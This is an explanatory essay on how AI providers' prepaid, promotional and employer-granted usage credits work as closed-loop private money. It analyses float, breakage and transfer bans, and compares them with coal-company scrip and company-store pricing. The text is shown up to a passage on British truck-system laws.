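# AI Provider Credits and Closed-Loop Compute Tokens: Lessons from Earlier Private Money

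## What AI credits are and how they resemble private money

An AI credit is a unit of value that a provider of artificial-intelligence services sells or gives to a customer and later accepts as payment for those services. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all issue such credits. A developer using one of their models through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another) usually prepays for a balance, which each request reduces. The company that creates the credit and owes service for it is the issuer. Redemption means handing the credit back for what it promises, and it is almost always "in kind" because the customer receives computing work and hardly ever money.

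In a closed loop, holders can spend a unit only with its issuer. A café's stamp card is a small example. Companies ran large closed loops long before AI. American mining firms, for instance, paid workers in tokens that only the company store accepted at full value. What happened to the people who held such units is the best available evidence of what would happen if a dominant provider issued AI credits and customers came to depend on them.

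### Model tokens and the cost of one request

Providers measure most of their work in model tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Providers count several categories separately. Input tokens are what the customer sends, and output tokens are what the model generates. Cached input tokens are text the provider has already processed for an earlier request and can reuse with less computation. Some models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a request before they answer. OpenAI leaves these out of the visible answer but bills them as output.

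Price lists quote dollars per million tokens. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's model for the hardest projects, Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gave the prices at its release in November: $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. The arithmetic is the one that OpenAI sets out in its rate card for enterprise customers. With I, C and O for the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens, a request to this model costs

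(I × $8 + C × $0.40 + O × $40) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a developer's first purchase is the default $10 of credits described in OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* (the minimum is $5). The developer asks for a summary of a 12,000-word report, which is about 16,000 tokens. The model generates 3,200 reasoning tokens, which the developer never sees, and a 600-word answer of 800 tokens. The input costs 12.8 cents and the 4,000 output tokens cost 16 cents, including 12.8 cents for the reasoning. The balance falls by 28.8 cents to $9.71. If the report is still in the cache, a follow-up question with 1,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 tokens of output costs about 9.4 cents, made up of 0.64 cents for the cached report, 0.8 cents for the new input and 8 cents for the output.

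When the balance reaches zero, requests fail with a billing error. OpenAI turns on automatic reloading by default when a customer sets up prepayment, so many customers will buy more credit before they run out. The cutoff can lag, leaving a negative balance that OpenAI deducts from the next purchase.

The balance in this example is a sum of dollars, and OpenAI can change how much work a dollar buys. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, cost $10 for input and $50 for output. At those prices, the $10 balance would have paid for 27 summaries like the first one, compared with 34 now. A price increase would have left the customer with fewer. OpenAI also warns that a lower price per token may not mean a lower bill, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and use different amounts of reasoning on the same task.

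### Five kinds of unit

Prepaid credits, like the $10 above, are the simplest kind. OpenAI requires all new API accounts to prepay. Google made prepayment the default for new Gemini API users in March 2026, with a minimum purchase of $10 and a maximum of $5,000, according to its *Billing* guide. Customers who have paid Google $1,000, and whose first payment is at least 30 days old, may get the option to pay at the end of the month instead. Prepayment therefore partly protects the provider against unpaid bills, since new customers extend credit to the provider until it trusts them enough to extend credit to them.

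Promotional credits cost the customer nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit of $20 to $200, depending on their plan. The credit expired 90 days after the subscriber claimed it, according to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*. The issuer also decides which of its products the credit can be used for. Google gives new cloud customers a $300 welcome credit, but since March 2026 it has not accepted that credit for the Gemini API.

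A subscription allowance is the amount of use that comes with a monthly fee. The subscriber has usage limits instead of a balance to spend. Most paid Claude plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, a subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for it to reset or buy "usage credits" and continue at standard API prices. OpenAI sells a similar top-up to ChatGPT subscribers. One account can therefore have both an allowance and prepaid credits, under different rules.

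Staff token budgets are amounts of AI use that an employer gives its workers. The best-known proposal came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, at the company's conference in March 2026. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won’t be enough to meet AI demand* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that he "could totally imagine" every engineer needing an annual token budget, worth about half of base pay and granted on top of it. Huang was describing something he expects to do, although the article's headline reported it as current practice. An engineer with base pay of $300,000 would get a $150,000 budget, enough for 3.75 billion output tokens at $40 per million. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* describes a simpler version that already exists, in which the owner of a company's account buys credits and staff draw on them once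 they reach the limits of their own seats. In both cases, the employer is the customer and gives workers permission to spend.

Compute tokens are digital units, often on a blockchain, that entitle their holder to AI or computing services. Venice, a smaller AI service, has one called DIEM. A holder who stakes a DIEM, by locking it up through Venice's website, receives $1 of Venice credit each day it stays locked. Unused credit expires at midnight UTC. The holder can also withdraw the token after a one-day wait and sell it. On November 9, 2026, the market price on FX Empire's *Diem (DIEM)* page was about $1,738. At that price, a buyer who used all the credit every day would need almost five years to receive services worth the purchase price. A guaranteed, permanent income of $365 a year would be worth about $7,300 at 5% interest, so buyers presumably doubt that Venice will be around to honour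 the promise indefinitely, or that they will have a use for the credit every day.

These units differ in who accepts them, whether holders can pass them on, and whether holders can turn them into cash.

| Unit | Who accepts it | Can the holder pass it on? | Can the holder turn it into cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credit | The issuer, often for one product only | No | No, apart from a few refund cases |
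| Promotional credit | The issuer, for products it selects | No | No |
| Subscription allowance | The issuer | No | No |
| Staff token budget | The provider that the employer has chosen | The employer can reassign it; the worker cannot | No |
| Compute token (DIEM) | Venice | Yes | Only by selling it to another buyer |

All five, including DIEM, are closed loops. A DIEM can change hands any number of times, but the last holder still has to spend it with Venice, which does not buy it back for dollars.

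OpenAI recently began letting ChatGPT customers buy new credits as a gift for another person, who claims them through a link, although it still forbids anyone to give away or resell credits they already hold. It has also recently begun selling gift cards through retailers in the United States. Redeeming a card adds dollars to an account balance that can pay for subscriptions, and OpenAI's *Using your ChatGPT balance* distinguishes that balance from usage credits. Both products are bought with ordinary money, but the recipient can spend the value only with OpenAI.

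### The terms of issue

A credit is worth what its issuer has agreed to do for the holder, and these agreements are short. The January 1, 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service credit terms* has eight clauses. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms*, in effect since March 4, 2024, applies to its business and API customers and is about a page long.

OpenAI's first two clauses define prepaid and promotional credits, and Anthropic's terms open in the same way. Under OpenAI's clause 3, credits are "not legal tender or currency", customers cannot exchange them for money except where the law requires it, and holding them confers no personal property right. OpenAI adds that they "have no equivalent value in fiat currency" (ordinary government money), which seems inconsistent with clause 1, where a prepaid credit represents the amount the customer has paid. Anthropic says its credits are not currency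 of any kind and "have no cash value". A regulator may or may not accept these descriptions.

Under clause 4, all sales are final, and OpenAI gives no refund except where the law requires one. Its credits expire a year after purchase unless OpenAI specified otherwise at the time. Anthropic's credits also last one year and are non-refundable, and any balance is cancelled when a customer closes the account. When credits expire, the issuer keeps the customer's money without having to provide the service, so the expiry period affects its earnings. Anthropic has just introduced an expiry period for individual subscribers. Usage credits sold to them before December 7, 2026 never expire, but those sold from that date generally last 12 months. Under OpenAI's *Canceling API pay-as-you-go service*, customers who only cancel their API plan can still spend their remaining credits.

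In clause 5, OpenAI makes customers responsible for checking their own balances and states that a balance is not a bank account, a digital wallet or a "stored value account". But it describes its gift card as a stored-value card. A user might hold both kinds of unit in one account, yet OpenAI places only the gift card in a category familiar from payments law.

Clause 6 bans transfer. OpenAI does not recognise any sale, gift or trade of credits, and it may cancel the credits without refund or close the account if someone attempts one. Anthropic also bans transfer and sale, and it limits use of the credits to the account holder, but its credit terms set no penalty.

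The last two clauses give OpenAI power over credits that customers have already bought. Clause 7 lets it suspend or terminate a balance, within the limits of the wider service agreement and the law. Clause 8 lets it change the terms at any time by posting a new version, and using a credit after that date counts as agreement. A customer with $500 in credits who dislikes the new terms can either spend the credits under those terms or let them expire. Anthropic's credit terms contain neither clause, but customers buy credits to cover usage at the prices on a page that Anthropic may update "from time to time", so Anthropic can change how much usage existing credits buy.

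Google's refund terms are more generous. Under its *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms*, last changed on March 24, 2026, a customer who moves from prepayment to paying in arrears gets the unused balance back in money. A customer who closes a prepaid account for any other reason forfeits the balance, though Google also sets out how customers can claim a refund where the law gives them a right to cancel. Otherwise the credits follow the usual pattern. They expire after twelve months, cannot be transferred or exchanged for cash, and earn no interest. Google also has customers agree that they are "not depositing money".

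A credit balance also does not guarantee service. OpenAI applies rate limits and monthly usage limits separately from the balance, so it can refuse a request from an account with plenty of credit. Google can suspend a customer's Gemini access over an overdue bill for another Google Cloud product, no matter how much prepaid credit the customer has.

### Private money and its four records

*Private Money in our Past, Present, and Future*, a short 2007 history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, defines private money as money issued by individuals or companies rather than a government. The issuers it describes include banks, railroads, canal companies, coal mines, merchants and farmers, and in most cases their money filled a gap left by official money. In the nineteenth century, the smallest banknotes were worth too much for everyday shopping and coins were scarce. Mines and lumber camps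 were far from any bank. When banks stopped paying out cash in the 1930s, employers and towns issued their own paper money.

Some private notes of the 1860s closely resembled AI credits. In 1862 Congress banned private notes of less than a dollar that were meant to circulate as money, and many issuers responded by denominating their notes in services, such as miles of rail travel. Like an AI credit, a railroad's note for a mile of travel was a promise that the issuer would provide its own service later, at its own convenience.

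AI credits also fill a gap, though a modest one. The summary in the example above would cost a little over a third of a cent on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on OpenAI's enterprise rate card. That is too little to justify a separate card payment, so a prepaid balance combines thousands of such charges into one payment. Unlike in the mining camp, there is no shortage of money to relieve, because the customer already had dollars.

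The larger difference is that people used private money to pay one another, which nobody can do with a prepaid AI credit. Some writers nonetheless describe AI usage as a currency. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the costs of AI agents, treats the model token as a medium of exchange and a unit of account, as well as an input to production, because providers everywhere bill by the token. But billing by the token makes it a measure of usage, not money. Utilities bill by the kilowatt-hour, which the survey offers as the token's industrial-age counterpart, and people don't use kilowatt-hours as money. Providers quote token prices in dollars, so the dollar is the unit of account. A million tokens from one model are also no substitute for a million from another, as the survey acknowledges in a footnote.

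With AI credits, as with private money, a company takes in value now in exchange for its own promise of something later, and it sets the terms of that promise. The Cleveland Fed's history suggests that how much the promise is worth to its holder depends on what backs it and how easily the holder can redeem it. Four bodies of experience each help answer a different question about AI credits.

- Company scrip, the tokens and paper that employers issued to workers, usually for spending at the employer's own store, can answer what workers lose when part of their pay is good in only one place.
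- Free-banking notes, the paper money of individual state-chartered US banks between 1837 and 1863, can answer how far people mark down a promise when redeeming it is difficult or the issuer is doubtful.
- Loyalty points, such as airline miles, can answer what issuers do with the power to decide how much a unit buys.
- The rules for stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a fixed amount of ordinary money, can answer what lawmakers demand of a private issuer once people rely on its unit to hold its value.

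All of this matters most for customers who cannot easily switch providers, and at the end of 2026 most buyers of AI can. In the comparison table that Anthropic published with *Claude Fable 5.2*, its most capable generally available model for technical work, Fable scores 49.1% on a hard coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Gemini leads on a test of business workflows, with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, and each costs a fifth less than the model it replaced. These are signs of a market with several strong sellers, so "a dominant provider" is a condition to examine and does not describe any company today.

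However, dominance can be local. Few coal companies mattered much to the national economy, but in a remote camp the company store could be the only shop. Similarly, an engineer whose employer buys AI from a single provider can spend their token budget only with that provider, though their salary is still in dollars.

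## What the issuer gains from selling its own unit

A provider could bill every customer after doing the work, as electricity companies do, at the same price per million model tokens. Prepayment protects the provider from unpaid bills. It also gives the provider the use of customers' money and lets it keep whatever they fail to spend. The size of that gain determines how large a bonus the provider can afford to offer and how much it would lose by letting customers cash out.

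### Float and breakage

Float is money the issuer has received for units that holders have not yet redeemed. It works like an interest-free loan from customers, who may lose it if the issuer goes bankrupt. The issuer can invest the money or borrow less elsewhere. (Employers who paid in company scrip made a similar saving, because they needed less cash on payday.) Breakage is the part of the units sold that holders never redeem. Compared with a customer who pays for each request as it happens, a customer who prepays brings the issuer an extra

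gain = interest rate × average unspent balance + breakage

Suppose a customer buys $10,000 of credits on January 1, spends $9,200 of them evenly over the year and lets the other $800 expire. The balance falls steadily from $10,000 to $800, so it averages $5,400. At 5% interest, the issuer earns $270 on it. The expired credits, known as breakage, add $800, for a total gain of $1,070.

The result depends heavily on how the customer behaves:

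| What the customer does with $10,000 of credits | Interest at 5% | Breakage | Issuer's gain | Share of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $9,200 evenly over a year; $800 expires | $270 | $800 | $1,070 | 10.7% |
| Spends all of it evenly over a year | $250 | $0 | $250 | 2.5% |
| Spends all of it evenly over one month | $21 | $0 | $21 | 0.2% |

Prepayment also saves the provider the cost of lending to its customers. If it instead billed monthly and allowed 30 days to pay, a customer using $9,200 of service a year would owe it about $1,150 on average, which would cost the provider about $58 a year in interest.

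Three-quarters of the gain in the first row is breakage, and the formula counts it in full because this customer bought more than it needed. Under pay-as-you-go, the issuer would have done the same work for $800 less. If the customer had instead planned to use the last $800 and gives up on that work when the credits expire, the issuer gains only the computing it no longer has to do, because it would have earned the $800 anyway. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving model tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.28 billion. At that rate of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the expired credits would save it about $120.

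Breakage also depends on customers' mistakes, which they can learn to avoid. If a business that lost $800 of credits last year buys $9,200 this year and spends them all, the issuer's gain falls to $230.

Starbucks benefits from float even though its customers spend quickly. They load money onto cards and earn loyalty points called Stars. According to the *Deferred Revenue* disclosure in its accounts, Starbucks owed customers $1,751.7 million in unspent card balances and Stars on September 28, 2025, up from $1,718.7 million a year earlier. In fiscal 2024 customers added $15.8 billion and Starbucks recognised $15.7 billion as revenue. The balance averaged about $1.64 billion that year, so Starbucks held a dollar for about 38 days on average before earning it. At 5%, interest on that balance would be $82 million a year, or about half a cent for each dollar that passed through. The balance hardly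 falls because some customers reload while others spend, so Starbucks in effect has a permanent, interest-free loan of more than $1.6 billion.

Starbucks's disclosure combines breakage and redemptions in one line, so it does not show how much revenue comes from breakage. US accounting rules encourage this. An issuer that can estimate how much credit customers will leave unspent records that amount as revenue gradually, as other customers redeem theirs. If it expects $800 of breakage on $10,000 of sales, it records about $1.09 of revenue for every dollar of credit customers redeem. By the time a credit expires, the issuer may already have counted the money as income.

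### Bonus credits

An issuer can return some of its gain as bonus credits to encourage customers to prepay. If a customer spends a bonus dollar on work they would otherwise have paid for, it costs the issuer a full dollar. In that case, the last column of the table also gives the largest bonus the issuer can afford: 10.7% for the customer who overbuys, 2.5% for the one who spends everything over a year, and almost nothing for the one who spends everything in a month. If the customer uses the bonus only for extra work, it costs the issuer just the computing. At 15 cents per dollar of credit, $1,070 would cover about $7,100 of bonus credits.

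The issuer can't tell in advance which customers will overbuy, so it has to offer everyone the same bonus. Those who overbuy would probably let the bonus expire with their other unused credits. Their losses help pay for the bonuses of customers who spend every credit.

Some companies have offered customers bonuses or discounts worth more than the interest they could earn on the prepaid money. *Some Economics of Private Digital Currency* (Gans and Halaburda, 2015) describes Facebook Credits, introduced in 2009 for buying things in games on Facebook's site. Five dollars bought 50 Credits and ten dollars bought 105, a 5% bonus. At 5% interest, Facebook would have had to hold the $10 for a year to earn the 50 cents that the bonus was worth, and players presumably bought Credits to use them much sooner than that. Amazon sold Coins, a similar unit for buying apps, at discounts of 5 to 10% depending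 on the size of the purchase.

One reason to offer such bonuses is price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for the same thing. Suppose a provider sells $1 million of service a month to small customers who would stay at the list price, and another $1 million to large customers who will go to a rival unless they get 10% off. Cutting the price for everyone would cost $200,000 a month. If the provider instead gives an 11.1% bonus on purchases above $50,000, the large customers get their 10% discount and the provider gives up only $100,000. (A bonus is always slightly less generous than a discount of the same percentage, because the customer has to pay the full price to get it.)

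The arrangement fails if customers can resell credits. A broker could buy them in bulk at 10% off and sell them to small customers at 5% off. The small customers would stop paying list price, and the provider would have cut its price for everyone. A provider therefore has a reason to ban transfers even if it earns nothing from float or breakage.

### Payment costs and bad debts

Prepayment also reduces the cost of collecting money. Suppose a card processor charges 30 cents plus 2.9% per payment. If a customer paid separately for the 28.8-cent report summary in the earlier example, the provider would pay 31 cents in fees. A $10 purchase of credits covers 34 such summaries and costs the provider 59 cents in fees, compared with about $10.50 for 34 separate payments.

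However, the provider could get most of this saving without credits by adding up the charges and billing the customer's card once a month. Gans and Halaburda similarly think that game console makers probably adopted prepaid points partly because card fees were a burden on small sales, and that the fees mattered less once merchants could combine small purchases into larger ones.

With monthly billing, the provider risks not being paid. If 2% of the $9,200 in the example went unpaid, the provider would lose $184 in revenue. If it had spare computing capacity, its actual loss would be only about $28, which is what the work cost. If it had none, it would lose close to the full $184, because a paying customer could have used the same machines. A provider that is short of chips therefore has more reason to insist on prepayment, at least from customers it doesn't know.

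### Cash for capacity

AI providers have to pay for computing capacity long before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic's recent filings for its planned share sale show how large the mismatch is. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of September 30, 2026. Its income is much less certain, because usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

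Prepaid credits bring the provider cash immediately, but the customer has no obligation to buy more. A contract with a minimum spend may bring in no cash when it is signed, but the customer must pay the minimum even if they use less, so the provider knows how much capacity it can safely order. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers towards non-cancelable, multi-year contracts of this kind, offering lower token prices in return.

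These contracts are still small next to the commitments. Anthropic's "remaining performance obligations", a standard measure of sales agreed but not yet recorded as revenue, were $13.8 billion on September 30, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. The September total is less than one quarter's revenue at the recent pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that the measure combines deferred revenue (money received for services still owed) with the unbilled part of non-cancelable contracts. Unspent prepaid credits would normally fall under deferred revenue, but neither EconoTimes nor Sacra gives a separate figure for them or for breakage.

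The total still gives a rough ceiling on the float. If the whole $13.8 billion were cash that customers had prepaid, 5% interest on it would be $690 million a year, or about 1% of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The actual interest must be lower, and probably much lower, because the total includes contracts that customers have yet to pay for. Interest on float is therefore a minor source of income for Anthropic. The company also has no urgent need for customers' prepayments, since it holds about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Breakage could matter more, but these figures are not enough to estimate it.

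### Why the issuer keeps the loop closed

Credits bring in little interest, yet issuers refuse to turn them back into cash. The simplest explanation is that refunds would reduce the issuer's gain. Under the formula, an $800 refund to the customer who overbought would cut that gain from $1,070 to $270. Economists have offered two more general explanations, each with assumptions that only partly hold for AI.

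Gans and Halaburda start with a platform that earns money from advertising, so it wants people to spend as much time on it as possible. Each user divides a fixed amount of time Z between the platform and paid work. User i spends x hours on the platform, earns a wage w for each of the remaining hours, and tries to maximise

v(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (Z − xᵢ)wᵢ

Here v is the enjoyment from the platform, which also rises with the time the other user, j, spends there. People use the platform until another hour of it is worth no more to them than an hour's wage, so those with higher wages use it less.

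The platform offers extras, such as better crops in a farming game, that make people want to spend more time there. Users can buy them or earn them by being active on the platform. Gans and Halaburda show that offering both options increases use at least as much as offering either one alone, because people with little money can earn the extras and people with little time can buy them.

Now suppose the platform buys back the credits people earn. If an hour of earning brings 10 credits and the platform pays 80 cents for each, someone who makes $6 an hour elsewhere can make $8 an hour by collecting credits. An hour of play now means giving up $8 instead of $6, so they play less. Others then enjoy the platform less and cut back too. Gans and Halaburda conclude that a platform of this kind has no reason to let users cash out, whatever the exchange rate. However, if people become more active because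 they want to earn credits for cash, they note that letting them cash out could help the platform. This might explain why the virtual world Second Life let users convert its Linden dollars back into US dollars.

Very little of this applies to a developer with a prepaid API balance, who doesn't earn credits by spending time on the platform, doesn't benefit when strangers use it more, and pays the provider directly. One variation does apply, in which the platform also counts sales of its unit as income. Gans and Halaburda find that the platform may then prefer to stop letting users earn the unit and make everyone buy it, which is mostly what AI providers do.

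Their account of Amazon Coins also fits promotional credits well. In 2013 Amazon announced that it would give customers millions of dollars' worth of Coins. Customers could have spent cash anywhere but had to spend Coins on Amazon's apps. The same reasoning applies to the promotional credits that Anthropic gave subscribers in April 2026. A provider that let people cash out such credits would be giving away money.

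The other explanation is that the issuer can invest the float, the money it holds until customers redeem their tokens. *Redeemable Platform Currencies* (You and Rogoff, 2019) models a company such as Amazon or Uber that sells tokens worth a fixed number of dollars on its own platform. The core assumption is that the company can earn a higher return on its investments than its customers can on theirs. Customers are therefore willing to lend to the company at a low rate by buying tokens, and the two sides can share the profit from the difference in returns.

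In the model, one unit of the service costs $1, and in each period a customer needs a unit with probability p. A dollar one period from now is worth β to the customer today, where β is a little below 1. Rogoff and You (2020), in slides also titled *Redeemable Platform Currencies*, give the highest price at which the company can sell M tokens to each customer when the tokens can't be traded:

P = [βp ÷ (1 − β(1 − p))]^M

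The expression in brackets is today's value of a dollar the customer will receive the first time they need the service. They use the last token the Mth time they need the service, so the expression is raised to the power of M. Every token sells for the same price, so the last token, which is worth the least, sets that price.

If customers can earn 5% a year on their money and need the service in half of all months, one token would sell for 99 cents. To sell each customer 12, the company would have to charge 91 cents each, because the customer expects to wait two years to use the twelfth. At 24 tokens, the price falls to 82 cents. Selling 12 raises $10.89. If the company can earn 15% a year on its money, the sales it gives up later are worth about $10.36 to it today, so it gains about 53 cents per customer.

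The issuer can earn more with what You and Rogoff call a "buy more and save more" price menu, which charges each customer what each successive token is worth to them. The same 12 tokens would then raise $11.39, and the issuer's gain would nearly double to $1.03.

When tokens are tradable, customers have less reason to pay the company a high price now, because they can buy from one another later. Anyone can also buy at the bulk discount and resell, which undermines the menu of prices. An earlier version of *Redeemable Platform Currencies* (Rogoff and You, 2023) finds that the company earns more from non-tradable tokens, although tradable ones would leave customers with a larger share of the benefit. The published version keeps that finding with one main exception, which is that tradable tokens can earn the company more if people find them useful enough outside the platform, as they do with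 ordinary money.

For AI credits, the first problem is the assumption about returns, which suits individuals whose money would otherwise sit in a current account at almost no interest, but not a start-up that pays 15% for its capital. Holding an average balance of $5,400 would cost that start-up $810 a year, three times the $270 the issuer gains, so no bonus paid out of interest on the float could make prepayment worthwhile for both sides.

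The 2020 slides also assume that the service costs nothing to produce, that the company never fails and that it can make credible commitments. Production costs are fairly low at Anthropic's average of 15 cents per dollar, but they are higher when capacity is short. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed the fall in its third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Customers will also pay less if they doubt that the issuer will survive or keep its terms. If customers saw a 3% chance each year that their tokens would become worthless, the price of 12 tokens in the example would fall from 91 cents each to about 85.

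The biggest difference is that AI providers sell credits every day, while the result about trading comes from a single sale of tokens. You and Rogoff also consider a company that keeps selling new tokens to replace those that customers have used. Customers then have little reason to hold more than a few, and the advantage of banning trade disappears. That resembles the API market, where customers can buy small amounts whenever they like. So the model's main result is a weak explanation for the ban on transferring AI credits, and bulk discounts and breakage explain it better. The model leaves out the gain from breakage because its tokens never expire. Resale would eliminate that gain, since customers would sell credits they didn't need to someone who did.

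*Market Power and Redeemable Loyalty Token Design* (Rogoff, He and You, 2024) predicts that a company with more market power tends to depend more on its tokens for revenue, and its data on airline and hotel loyalty programmes fit this prediction. Loyalty points are usually a reward for spending, so the comparison with prepaid credits is loose. But the result suggests that if one AI provider pulled far ahead of the others, more of its sales would involve prepaid or restricted units. Anthropic now has to offer lower prices to get businesses to commit in advance, and a provider without strong rivals would have less need to.

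## Wages paid in the employer's own unit: company scrip and token budgets

A customer who dislikes an issuer's terms can refuse to buy its credits, but a worker has less choice when the issuer is also the employer, because the unit may replace money the worker has already earned. Coal companies in the United States issued such a unit, called company scrip, for decades. Economists have since estimated what it cost the miners, and their findings are relevant to the AI usage budgets that employers now give their staff.

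### How coal scrip worked

Coal companies usually paid wages once or twice a month. Scrip let a miner use some of his wages before payday:

1. The miner dug coal, and the company office added his earnings to his account.
2. If he ran short before payday, he asked the office for scrip, up to the amount he had already earned. A clerk gave him the tokens and recorded the same amount as a deduction.
3. He spent the scrip at the company store, where prices were the same in scrip as in cash.
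4. On payday the company subtracted the scrip, along with rent and other charges, and paid him the rest in money. He could usually exchange any scrip he still had for money at par.

Suppose a miner earned $50 over two weeks and drew $20 in scrip. On payday the company subtracted the $20 and perhaps $6 for rent and mining supplies, then paid him the remaining $24 in cash. If he still had $3 of scrip, he could hand it in for $3.

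The economist Price Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, found that miners generally received some cash and were not permanently in debt to the store, contrary to the popular picture. Scrip was an advance on wages, and miners received the balance in cash on payday. Lawrence Boyd (2003), in *The Company Town*, an encyclopedia article that covers both Fishback's work and his own, reports that companies seldom carried a miner's debt for more than two weeks and that most miners lost no more than 60% of their pay to scrip deductions.

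Scrip was cheap to issue. Richard Timberlake, an economist who wrote about scrip as private money in the 1980s, compared the cost of 5,000 tokens worth an average of 25 cents each, about $150, with the $1,250 in cash that a company would otherwise have needed. The company had $1,100 left for other uses, which was worth $55 a year at 5% interest. It could reissue the tokens as they came back through the store, so the saving lasted as long as the tokens did.

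The store's trade was worth more than that. At Stonega Coke and Coal, a Virginia company with about 1,400 men in 1915, miners used coupons or charge accounts for 85 to 97% of their purchases at company stores. A miner who could draw scrip had little reason to spend cash there. Fishback calculates that these stores made a net profit of 10 to 15% of sales between 1910 and 1915, and about 6% from 1916 to 1929. On the $20 of scrip in the example, the profit would be $2 to $3 in the earlier years and a little over $1 later.

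Miners could spend scrip only on what the company sold. To buy elsewhere before payday they needed cash, and at some mines only the better workers could get a cash advance. Others sold their scrip. In West Virginia in 1908, saloons, shopkeepers and private buyers paid 65 to 85% of face value for it and used it to buy provisions at the company store. As with other private money, the discount was the price of turning restricted money into cash. Selling scrip was also an expensive way to borrow. A miner who sold $10 of scrip for $7.50 two weeks before payday gave up $2.50 to get $7.50 early, which is 33% interest for two weeks. Most companies banned these sales, much as OpenAI and Anthropic now ban the resale of credits.

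### What the company store charged

Fishback points out that miners often sold scrip at a discount to buy services the company didn't offer, so the discount is weak evidence about the store's prices. People have complained about those prices for as long as company towns have existed. In the 1910 census of mines, many companies reported that mining lost money and that sales to their own workers kept them in business. In 1913 Lawrence Lynch, writing in *Political Science Quarterly*, found that companies charged miners an average markup of 62% on the black powder they needed to blast coal.

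The best price data come from the US Coal Commission, a federal inquiry that surveyed stores in 1922. Prices in New River and Kanawha, two mining districts in southern West Virginia, were about 9% and 5% higher than in nearby Charleston. In the other districts, prices were no higher than in the nearest city. The Commission also found that company stores charged 4.2% more than independent ones in southern West Virginia and 7% more in Alabama.

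These premiums are modest for shops whose customers were supposedly trapped. Food took about 45% of a miner's budget in southern West Virginia, so paying 4.2% more for it raised the cost of living by about 1.9%, and paying 9% more raised it by about 4%. The companies did not keep all of the extra money. Freight from Charleston accounted for about half of the difference in the price of flour in the New River district, and 22% of the difference for oats.

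Fishback's explanation is that mines had to compete for workers. Miners cared about their real wages, meaning what their pay would buy. If one company's store raised their cost of living by 4%, the company would have to pay about 4% more than nearby mines to keep them. During one upturn, a non-union operator attracted workers by cutting store prices "to the bone". Of the men who came to Stonega's mines on company transport between 1910 and 1923, 16 to 37% a year left without doing any work, often for other mines. Wages also adjusted for other parts of the employment package. Boyd reports Fishback's finding that companies with exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4% less.

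This protection was weaker in a slump, when other mines weren't hiring. Fishback also accepts that miners found it harder to compare store prices than wages, so a company could have exploited this by raising its store prices before cutting wages.

### Changing mines and changing districts

Boyd's research suggests that miners with company stores were much worse off than the store prices alone imply. The Coal Commission had declined to compare living conditions between districts because the miners' habits were so different. Boyd found that about 90% of the food items on the Commission's lists also appeared in other districts, and used them to build a common price index. Food cost as much as 15% less in states such as Illinois and Ohio, where few miners lived in company towns, and incomes there were higher. After adjusting for food prices, Boyd estimated that real incomes were about 70% higher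 in a district like Illinois.

Store prices explain only a small part of that gap. If food cost 15% less in Illinois and real incomes were 70% higher, money incomes must have been about 45% higher (1.70 × 0.85 = 1.445). Boyd's index covers only food, which made up 30 to 45% of miners' spending. If other prices were the same everywhere, the cost of living in Illinois was only 5 to 7% lower, and the gap in real income falls to 50 to 55%. Illinois was also a union stronghold, while most southern mines were non-union, which probably explains much of the rest.

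Fishback and Boyd can both be right about prices and pay because Fishback mostly compares stores and mines that competed for the same miners, while Boyd compares whole districts. A miner in New River could walk to another mine if his own store overcharged him, so no store could charge much more than those nearby. Moving his family to Illinois was much harder, so every mine in New River could pay less than the Illinois mines and still find workers. Boyd concludes that miners could move within districts but not between them.

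Their real disagreement is over that conclusion. Fishback rejects a similar claim by the historian David Corbin, arguing that many men moved in and out of coal mining altogether. But a gap of 50% is hard to explain if moving was easy, even allowing for the unions. For a worker paid partly in an employer's unit, the number of other employers within reach therefore matters more than the store's markup.

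The price figures also do not measure companies' power over their workers. Miners rented their houses from the company on leases that it could usually end with five days' notice, and companies evicted strikers. A miner who quarrelled with the company could therefore lose his job, his house and his credit at the store in the same week. Some companies also kept pedlars and deliveries from independent shops out of town. History Matters' *Store Pay Is Our Ruin*, which presents the workers' side, describes how scrip and company stores made miners more dependent on their employers.

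### The law on wages in kind

Britain restricted the practice first. Parliament banned the "truck system", the payment of wages in goods or store credit, in 1831, but scrip survived for decades. *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent-seeking state in Britain* estimates that in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, coal companies' scrip was equal to at least 9 to 24% of the value of English country or Scottish banknotes. In some areas it made up 38% of all wages. The study also argues that the government was partly protecting its own income, since every shilling of scrip in use reduced the state's profit from issuing money.

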